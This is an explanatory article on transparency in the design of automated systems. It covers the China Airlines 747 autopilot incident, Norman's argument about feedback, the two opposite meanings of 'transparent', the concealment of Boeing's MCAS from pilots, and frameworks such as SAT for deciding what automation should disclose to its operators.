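# What transparency means in automated systems, and why designers have no agreed standard for it

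## Why operators need to see what automation is doing

Transparency, in the design of automated systems, means making a machine's goals, activity, reasoning or limits visible to the person who answers for its work. The idea belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and it responds to a practical difficulty. People who hand a task to a machine usually stay responsible for the outcome. They have to step in when the machine fails, and they do that badly if they have lost track of what it was doing. (Elsewhere the same word can mean nearly the reverse, automation so smooth that its user stops noticing it.)

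Automation is a machine's performance of a function that a person used to perform or could perform. Parasuraman and Riley used similar wording in a 1997 paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Both definitions include a program that only recommends a course to a ship's navigator, as well as the autopilot that steers. The operator is the person who supervises, directs or takes over from automation while it works.

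Supervising an automated system is a different job from doing the task by hand. Woods noted early on, in *Cognitive Technologies*, that automatic control had moved people away from the perceptual and motor skills of manual work and towards monitoring, planning and managing faults. Researchers call the new job supervisory control. The operator may have little to do for most of a shift, but when something breaks, they have to work out what has happened and take over, sometimes within seconds.

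### A 747 over the Pacific

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine lost power. With less thrust on that side, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. The situation called for rudder, but the autopilot could not use it, so it had to turn the wheel further and further as the aircraft slowed.

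The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to trace the wheel's movement to about 7 degrees, then about 20, then 22.9, the most the autopilot could apply. The wheel stayed there, and the autopilot remained engaged without handing over control while the aircraft rolled through level and on to the right. About a minute later the captain disconnected it, but only to lower the nose faster and regain speed. By then the aircraft had banked 64 degrees. It rolled over and fell to about 9,500 feet before the captain came out of cloud, saw the horizon and regained control. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

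The flight engineer had reported the engine failure, so the crew knew about it, and the airline's manual did not class the loss of one engine in cruise as an emergency. But the crew missed how much correction the autopilot was applying and how little more it could apply.

### Awareness, workload and trust

The crew lacked what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. On the 747, this would have meant seeing that the wheel had turned, understanding that the autopilot was compensating for a dead engine to keep the aircraft level, and foreseeing that it would soon run out of travel. Mica Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, stresses that operators need to be aware of the automation's own state as well as the task and the surroundings. She finds that they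 often understand that state poorly and ask questions such as "What's it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" A NASA lecture classifies the China Airlines accident as a first-level failure, meaning a failure to notice.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands of the operator. It depends on the person's capacity as well as the task, so a display that suits an experienced controller can overwhelm a new one. Automation generally lowers workload, which is a large part of its appeal, but it tends to help most with routine work and least in an emergency, when the operator is busiest.

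Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person who trusts automation expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A person relies on automation by engaging it or following its advice. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to set it up. Trust matters most where the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and it serves the operator well only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do.

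Poorly calibrated trust leads to two opposite errors, whose standard names, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying too much on automation. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. When automation gives advice, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice. A designer who pushes operators to trust automation more, or less, can easily reduce one error while increasing the other.

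### Norman's argument about feedback

By the late 1980s many people blamed accidents like the China Airlines dive on "overautomation". Their argument was based on the control loop, in which someone compares the actual state of a system with the desired one, corrects the difference, and checks again. A pilot flying by hand is part of that loop and so stays informed, but automation takes over the correcting and leaves the pilot outside. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, published in 1990, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) agreed that the crews in such accidents were out of the loop, but he blamed the absence of continual feedback rather than automation itself.

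His best evidence that a silent colleague can leave someone as far out of the loop as a silent machine is an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a fatal heart attack, and the first officer had not realised it because this captain hardly ever answered callouts. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Similar failures occurred when United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

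Norman also described a thought experiment in which a captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. From the captain's seat, both flights are automated. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably remark on it, and the captain would then look for a cause. Something like this happened on a flight reported to NASA's safety reporting system in 1987. A fuel leak was unbalancing the aircraft while the autopilot quietly compensated, and the second officer mentioned a fuel reading he could not explain. His comment led the captain to send him to look at the wing, notice the cocked control wheel, and find that the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

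The NTSB had explained the 747 accident differently, naming the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot contributing. Had he disconnected the autopilot at the first sign of engine trouble, as his training recommended, he would have had to make the growing correction himself. The NTSB's explanation suggests that pilots should fly by hand more, while Norman's suggests that automation should give better feedback, and the NTSB's findings partly support both. In Norman's favour, the investigators concluded that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the control wheel showed the situation getting worse, and the captain did not regularly scan the wheel. But once the roll had begun, the attitude indicator showed it plainly, and the captain missed it even though he was staring at the airspeed indicator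 right beside it.

Norman was clear that putting information somewhere in the cockpit is not enough to count as feedback. In all three of his cases the information was technically available, but nobody drew attention to it. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the position of the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

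Norman thought designers leave feedback out partly from insensitivity, but mainly because the automation does not need it. A designer asked to control some function has finished once the device controls it, so a display for the human supervisor looks like an extra. The usual remedy is to give each instrument an alarm that sounds at a single threshold, which produces a clutter of unreliable warnings. Norman wanted feedback closer to the running talk of a good crew, informative without being intrusive, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual wheel correction, but the next accident would involve another system and another anomaly. To cover the general case, the automation would have to monitor its own monitoring. Attempts at the time tended to give operators either too little feedback or a stream of intrusive comments.

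### The automation conundrum

Norman concluded that automation was at an awkward middle level, able to take over the work but unable to handle every abnormality, and that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. He later summarized his paper as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete. Endsley's later work suggests that making automation more intelligent may be hazardous as long as a person has to stand by. She describes an "automation conundrum" in which adding automation, and making it more reliable and robust, leaves its supervisors less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that she attributed this to complacency, excessive trust and boredom, which all get worse as the automation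 improves.

Figures that Endsley took from self-driving trials in California suggest how more reliable automation can make drivers less attentive. In 2017 Mercedes-Benz's test cars went 4.5 miles between disengagements, the points at which automated driving stopped and the driver took over. Waymo's went 5,596 miles, up from 1,244 two years earlier. Having to take over every few miles constantly reminds a driver to watch the road, and without those reminders, a driver who covers thousands of miles without incident comes to believe that watching is pointless. Yet by Endsley's figures human drivers averaged about 490,000 miles per crash, and the cars still needed an alert person behind the wheel.

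*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled studies by how much of a task the automation performed, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had poorer situation awareness and did worse when they returned to manual control. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews an experiment in which people caught more automation failures when the automation was less reliable, but still detected errors less well than people doing the task manually. The same review reports that complacency is more likely when nothing explains the automation's behaviour, which is one of the more direct reasons to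 expect that explanation might help.

People also have to intervene in automated systems other than vehicles. Nash (2024) examined 189 software incidents that involved automation and found that people had to step in to resolve 75 percent of them. The sample includes only cases where something had already gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often automation deals with trouble unaided.

### From feedback to observability

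Researchers had other names for the remedy long before "transparency" became the usual term. Norman called it feedback, which his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* had paired with visibility, the principle that users should be able to tell a device's state by looking at it. Parasuraman and Riley wrote about the saliency of automation state indicators, meaning how noticeable those indicators are.

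*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) brought observability to prominence. Christoffersen and Woods criticized the habit of tracing every failure to human error, and argued that many systems work only because resourceful people make up for machines that give them too little information. They said automation needs two properties from the start of its design to become a team player. Observability lets users see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need. Observability requires more than a status light, since a light marked "autopilot engaged" would have stayed lit throughout the 747's roll. It is also of limited use without directability, because an operator who sees trouble coming must be able to change the machine's course. *Balancing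 Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) still makes a similar distinction between transparency, which lets the operator understand the system, and oversight, which also requires the authority and the means to intervene.

An operator who can follow what the automation is doing and what it will do next should have better situation awareness, notice abnormalities sooner, and judge more accurately when to rely on the automation and when to take over. That ought to reduce both misuse and disuse. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this a potential "free lunch", because transparency would ease the automation conundrum while the operator kept the benefits of automation. They are less sure about workload. More information takes more effort to absorb, but a display that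 shows the machine's state directly may spare the operator the work of inferring it.

A designer still has to decide what to show, to whom, when and in what form. The 747's display could have shown the angle of the wheel, how much more correction the autopilot could make, or why it was correcting. The captain was concentrating on his airspeed and the flight engineer was busy with the engine, so the designer would have had to choose which of them to alert. A message at 7 degrees might have been one more nuisance, while one at 22.9 degrees would have come only seconds before the wings passed level. A number, a tone and a spoken message would each have competed differently with what the crew was already doing. The timing and tone of such messages are still a problem in much newer machines. An engineer quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a 2026 blog post,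 complained that AI agents ask for human attention like children who announce an unopened juice box as urgently as a cut finger.

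## Two opposite meanings: automation that disappears and automation that shows itself

Designers of automation use "transparent" in two opposite ways. In some fields the word is praise for a machine that its users no longer notice, like a window, and in others for a machine whose workings they can see, like a watch with a glass back. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call these seeing-through and seeing-into transparency. They were writing for the US nuclear industry, which will have to choose between the two meanings for its control rooms, and they worried that engineers from different disciplines would misunderstand each other about what a "transparent" design was supposed to do.

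### Machines that users should not notice

Seeing-through transparency is easiest to understand in teleoperation, where a person controls a distant robot, such as one on the seabed. The operator moves a control device, the robot copies the movement, and the equipment sends back what the robot sees and touches. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) describes the ideal, in which the robot tracks the operator's hand exactly and the operator does not feel the equipment. A delay on the communication link spoils the effect because the operator feels an object some time after the robot touches it. Similarly, a transparent exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, follows the wearer's limbs without noticeable resistance.

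Designers of computer networks and mobile phone systems use the word in the same way. Someone opening a shared file does not need to know which server holds it, and a caller on a train does not notice the phone switching from one mast to the next. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot moves a stick and a computer works out how far to move the control surfaces, but the pilot has the impression of flying the aircraft directly. Skraaning and colleagues consider this an elegant use of the principle, because engineers can model the control methods completely and make them robust enough to hide from the pilot.

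Engineers can also measure this kind of transparency fairly directly. An exoskeleton's resistance is a force, and a robot's tracking error is a distance. They have no equally simple measure of how well an operator understands a machine. This may be one reason Alonso and de la Puente found many mature algorithms for mechanical transparency but far fewer, all recent, for making a robot's behaviour observable or predictable.

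### Seeing into the machine, and the word "apparency"

Human factors researchers generally mean the opposite, although they disagree about what a designer should make visible. Van de Merwe and colleagues compare the two meanings. In teleoperation, the designer hides the automation to make the operator more aware of the remote environment, while in supervision the designer exposes it so that the operator is more aware of the automation itself.

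Alonso and de la Puente call transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings packed into it. Robotics uses most of these meanings. Their review covers exoskeletons that the wearer should not feel, as well as robots that explain their actions in ordinary language.

Skraaning and colleagues would prefer a separate word, "apparency", for the seeing-into sense. They credit it to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, whose 1978 report was about undersea teleoperators. In that field, transparent equipment is equipment the operator does not feel. "Apparency" cannot easily mean its own opposite, since nobody would call a hidden machine apparent. Even so, Skraaning and colleagues write "seeing-into transparency" through most of their own report, and van de Merwe and colleagues say "apparent" would be better but still use "transparent".

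### Black, translucent and glass boxes

Skraaning and colleagues also sort design approaches by how far an operator can see into the automation. The terms "black box" and "glass box" were already in use, and they added "translucent box" after reading about explainable artificial intelligence, the effort to make complex AI systems understandable to people. They relate the boxes to three depths of understanding.

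| Box | What the operator can see | Understanding it aims at | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Inputs and outputs only | Minimal: the automation seems invisible | Fly-by-wire controls |
| Translucent | A useful but limited view of the inside | Attainable: a simplified rationale for what the automation does | No established design method |
| Glass | The inner workings | Full: a deep grasp of how the automation functions | Displays built on seeing-into frameworks |

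The translucent box is meant for automation that is too complex for an operator to understand fully but too important to accept blindly. Skraaning and colleagues found no method for designing one, so they suggest borrowing from relationships in which one party understands the other only partly, such as those between an employer and a butler, a hunter and a dog, or a rider and a horse, where the rider can learn what makes the horse nervous without knowing how its brain works.

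However, a simplified rationale is risky because it is meant partly to build trust, and a plausible story can lead operators to trust a machine that does not deserve it. Skraaning and colleagues leave open what might go wrong if designers inform operators only on a "need to know" basis.

The black box category includes two different kinds of system. Engineers understand how fly-by-wire controls work and deliberately hide the workings from pilots, whereas deep learning systems are opaque because even their developers have trouble interpreting them. The classification also depends on the observer, since a controller can be a glass box to the engineer who wrote it and a black box to the pilot who flies with it. A glass box lets the operator see what the automation is doing but not necessarily control it, which is why Christoffersen and Woods wanted automation to be directable as well.

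### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, and the crashes killed all 346 people aboard. (Skraaning and colleagues misprint the total as 364.) On both flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

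The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces MCAS to Boeing's decision to fit larger, more efficient engines to an existing aircraft instead of designing a new one. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. As a result, at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), thrust tended to raise the nose further, towards a stall, in which the wing loses lift. In one certification manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken where the rules require a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found they were not enough, and used software instead.

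MCAS was supposed to make the MAX handle like the 737s that pilots already knew, without pilots noticing the software. This is a very pure form of seeing-through transparency.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked on the aircraft as Boeing delivered them. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later. To stop it for good, the crew had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

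Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS lowered the nose repeatedly because the reading never dropped.

Boeing had reason to expect faulty readings. Bloomberg, cited by the House committee, counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another wrote the following June that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty, but it did not do so on either accident flight.

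An earlier version of MCAS, on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, had several protections that the MAX version lacked. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose, and the pilot could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

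### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

Boeing at first considered making MCAS visible to pilots. A design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up of a cockpit light to show pilots when MCAS had failed to activate. Boeing later dropped the light, explaining that the warning light for "speed trim", an older function that also moves the stabiliser, would cover such failures. Employees were still undecided in 2014, according to an internal email. A failure would count as minor if the cockpit signalled it and major if it did not, but the email also included the question, "after all, what would the crew do?"

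Boeing had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify on the MAX with "Level B" training, which they could complete through lectures or computer lessons, without a flight simulator. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The employees at the meeting agreed to call it MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

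On the morning of 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Forkner evidently meant that crews would not notice MCAS, but a human factors specialist could have taken him to mean that crews would be able to see everything it did.

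Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, later told Congress that the company had wanted to give pilots only the information they needed to fly the aircraft. The argument has merit, and Skraaning and colleagues agree that exposing the workings of every automatic function would overload an operator. But the 2013 minutes are about cost, certification and training, and do not support it as the main motive. Boeing also points out that it told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House committee's Democratic staff criticised the company severely in the committee's report, but wrote that it is difficult to know whether the omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

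The people who had to approve MCAS did not fully understand it either. A review by several aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments spread across disconnected groups, which made its implications hard to recognise. Boeing's own chief project engineer for the MAX approved the design without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

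### What the crews could and could not see

On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning of an approaching stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS caused none of this, because it could not act until the crew retracted the flaps. When they did, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS moved it again. The crew then briefly extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly in the last few cases.

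The pilots could feel the nose dropping and the column getting heavier. They could also see the cockpit wheel that turns with the stabiliser, which was the most direct evidence of what MCAS was doing. But speed trim also turns that wheel, harmlessly, in normal flight. Indonesia's investigators, whom the House committee quotes, thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

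The crew could not see that MCAS existed, that it was active, or that a sensor had triggered it. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert the crew when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which left more than 80 percent of the fleet without it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the malfunction set off a series of events that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

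Another crew had flown the same aircraft immediately before, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. The NTSB reports that they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and used manual trim for the rest of the flight. He had worked out what to do from the effects, without knowing their cause. After landing, he reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), nobody repaired the problem before the next flight because the entry about the defect was incomplete.

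By the time of the Ethiopian crash, pilots had more information. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered a revision to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing had then sent airlines a message explaining MCAS. On Ethiopian 302 the left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right one, and the crew received much the same warnings as the Lion Air crew. After two MCAS activations they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows short bursts of electric trim, which suggests that the switches were back on, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

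The Ethiopian flight suggests that the crews needed more than knowledge of MCAS. Its crew found the right switches, but only after MCAS had left the aircraft badly out of trim.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control in cars is a good counterexample to the idea, suggested by the MAX, that automation needs seeing-into transparency. The system compares the direction the driver is steering with the way the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. The driver does not have to approve or understand the correction, and may not notice it. Skraaning and colleagues credit the technology with saving thousands of lives worldwide every year, citing a US government estimate among other sources. They see little technical reason to design it in the seeing-into style.

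The lives saved are strong evidence that stability control works, but weaker evidence that it should stay silent, because nobody seems to have compared the ordinary version with one that tells the driver more. Still, a driver in the middle of a skid probably could not use an explanation. A car has one brake pedal, so the driver could not brake a single wheel even with perfect information.

Carmakers also tell drivers that stability control exists. Owners' manuals describe it, and cars commonly have a dashboard light that comes on if it fails. Its designers decided that drivers don't need to follow what it is doing while it works, which is a separate decision from whether to tell them about it. With MCAS, Boeing decided both that pilots didn't need to follow what the system was doing and that they didn't need to be told it existed.

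### When is it safe to hide automation?

Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance on when a designer should choose seeing-through or seeing-into transparency. Comparing MCAS with stability control suggests some tests for choosing between them, but two cases are not enough to prove a rule.

One obvious difference is reliability, but the effect of a fault matters as well as how often one occurs. A stability control system that switches itself off leaves the driver with an ordinary car, which most people can drive safely most of the time. MCAS did not switch itself off when its sensor failed, and could keep lowering the nose while the false reading lasted. Skraaning and colleagues themselves wonder whether a hidden MCAS would have been acceptable with consistent readings from several sensors, better sensor maintenance and a less confusing cockpit.

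Whether the user will need to intervene seems even more important. Skraaning and colleagues write that Boeing presumed MCAS would be fail-safe and never need a pilot's help. But according to the NTSB, Boeing did consider that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. The pilots were therefore the backup for a system that Boeing had removed from their manuals. A designer can reasonably hide automation from someone who will never have to deal with its failures, but Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots to correct them.

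Boeing's tests of that assumption were also unrealistic. Engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement, so the test pilots faced none of the other warnings. Even without those warnings, one test pilot in a 2012 session took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome "catastrophic", while another responded in about four seconds, according to the House committee. The committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. After the crashes, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said there was a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and the experience of crews who faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time".

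The time available also affects how much automation should show, though not always in the same way. A driver in a skid has no time to read anything, which favours automation that works silently. The Lion Air crew struggled with MCAS for several minutes, long enough to use a clear diagnosis if the cockpit had displayed one. Yet Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would react within seconds. A pilot with only seconds must recognise the problem at once, which takes prior training or a very simple cue rather than a detailed display.

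### Would a better display have saved the aircraft?

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a 2022 journal article, calls the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". The crews knew far too little, but whether showing them more would have prevented the crashes would have depended on what Boeing showed them.

The light that Boeing considered in 2012 would probably have been little direct help, because it was meant to warn pilots when MCAS failed to activate, and on both flights MCAS activated when it should not have. The light would at least have made pilots aware that MCAS existed. A working sensor alert would have been more useful, since it would have pointed to the original fault. But a crew that had never heard of MCAS would have had no reason to connect a disagreement between two sensors with a stabiliser that kept moving.

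A light showing that MCAS was active would have been better still, because it would have distinguished MCAS from speed trim. Combined with training, it might well have led the Lion Air crew to the cutout switches. But it would also have added another signal in a cockpit where the column was shaking and the instruments disagreed. The NTSB noted a similar problem on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. A succession of failure messages did not help that crew identify the cause, which was blocked speed probes. The NTSB recommended design standards for diagnostic tools, rather than simply more alerts on the MAX. These tools would make failure indications clearer and show crews which action to take first.

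There is a stronger case for better training than for any single warning light. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) summarises the Indonesian finding that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction, and that design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems combined to cause the crash. A crew that had practised the failure in a simulator, with all its warnings, would have had a better chance of using the cutout switches before the aircraft was badly out of trim. But the Ethiopian crash is a reason not to rely on written instructions alone, and the success of the earlier Lion Air crew shows that pilots did not strictly need to know about MCAS.

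Sensor design probably mattered most. On both accident flights, the sensors' readings already differed before MCAS first activated, by about 20 degrees on one aircraft and 59 on the other. Software that compared the readings could have kept MCAS from acting on the false one, whatever the pilots knew. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes a redesign of the way the sensors work with MCAS as Boeing's most significant change to the aircraft, and the House committee confirms that the new version of MCAS relies on both sensors.

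Even with that change, pilots still need a display. When two sensors disagree, software with only those two readings cannot determine which is correct, so the safe response is for MCAS to stop working. The pilots are then flying an aircraft that may handle differently near a stall from the one they trained on, and they need to know it. A light indicating that MCAS is unavailable, much like the one in the 2012 mock-up, would alert them.

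## Frameworks that list what a system should disclose

A failure light for MCAS would give pilots one fact about one function. When automation plans a route or steers a ship, the designer has to choose among many more facts. Researchers have written frameworks that list the kinds of information a system should disclose. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compares four of them by what they recommend disclosing, how and when. The frameworks overlap a good deal, but they are based on different definitions of transparency, which affect what a designer builds and how anyone could check it.

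### Five definitions

Skraaning and colleagues define transparency with nuclear control rooms in mind. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, discusses "agents", meaning robots or software that pursue goals with some independence. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), which Lyons wrote while at the US Air Force's basic research office, discusses robots. Endsley and two colleagues published a much shorter definition in 2003, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) combines it with the Army's definition.

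| Source | What transparency is |
| --- | --- |
| Skraaning and colleagues | The principle that operators should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects |
| Chen and colleagues | A quality of an interface: its ability to help an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning |
| Lyons | The information that a person may need from a robot before, during or after working with it, including what the robot has understood about the person |
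| Endsley | "the understandability and predictability of the system" |
| National Academies | Endsley's and the Army's wording together, divided into real-time display transparency and backward-looking explainability |

Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a property of the display, while other researchers treat it as a state of the operator's mind. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, defines it as the operator's awareness of an agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intentions. The review cites Chen and colleagues for this definition, although theirs is about the interface.

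Whether transparency is defined as a property of the display or as the user's awareness changes how a designer would show that a system is transparent. An engineer can check a display against a list before anyone uses it, but has to test people to find out what they are aware of. The control wheel in the China Airlines 747 made the autopilot's effort observable, yet the captain missed it. Defining transparency as awareness also makes "transparency improves awareness" true by definition, so no experiment can test it. Endsley's wording falls somewhere between the two definitions, because whether a system is understandable depends on who is using it, and a display that an experienced navigator follows easily may baffle a trainee.

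The definitions also differ in content. Skraaning and colleagues give the longest list, which they revised as they kept finding new expectations in the literature. It includes the automation's responsibilities and its effects, which the Army's definition leaves out. Endsley's definition has no list, so a designer may show anything that makes the system easier to understand and predict.

The frameworks also differ on when people should get information about a system. Lyons counts training before a mission as a way to provide transparency. The National Academies committee separates a display's real-time account of what an AI system is doing from explanations of the logic behind an action or recommendation. It expected that in fast-moving operations, explanations would mainly improve the operator's mental model (a working idea of how the system behaves) for future use. The committee also reports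 a disagreement about systems that learn. Endsley and others think real-time displays will matter more for these systems because operators' mental models will go out of date. Others think operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works, and will have to learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

In most of the definitions, information flows only from the machine to the person. Lyons adds what the robot has inferred about the person, such as how busy the operator is, but the robot is still the one disclosing it. A later version of the Army's model is two-way, because it also requires people to make their goals and reasoning clear to the machine.

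### Purpose, process and performance

The oldest framework comes from research on trust. Lee and See, building on earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, argued that people base their trust in automation on its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why designers built the automation and whether the operator is using it as the designers intended. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. Performance is how well it works now and has worked in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is.

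Chen and colleagues illustrate the three with an unmanned vehicle. The operator should know that the vehicle's current purpose is to detect threats along a route. The operator should also know whether its algorithm only monitors an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. Third, the operator should know that the vehicle tends to be unreliable in some terrain but can mark threats accurately with a laser pointer.

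The same three headings would have covered most of the information the 737 MAX crews lacked: what MCAS was for, that it depended on a single sensor, and that this sensor disagreed with the other one.

John Lee proposed in 2012 that designers should show operators a system's purpose, process and performance, together with the history of each. He recommended simplified forms, such as integrated graphics, to limit how much operators had to read. His proposal applied an account of why people trust machines to the design of displays, which it fits imperfectly. A system's purpose seldom changes during a shift, so an operator can learn it in training, whereas its performance can change within minutes. The framework also does not clearly cover what the automation will do next, which is often what an operator most wants to know.

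### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model lists the agent's plans and predictions separately from the other information a system should disclose. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the model dominated human factors research on transparency for more than five years after it appeared.

Chen and colleagues combined three earlier ideas in their framework. They took purpose, process and performance from Lee, and three levels (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) from Endsley's theory of situation awareness. They also took the "beliefs, desires, intentions" framework from computer science. It describes an agent by its information about the world, the goals it might pursue and the goals it has committed to.

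Level 1 of SAT covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind these and the constraints and opportunities the agent considered. Level 3 covers the agent's predictions, including the likely consequences of its plan, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

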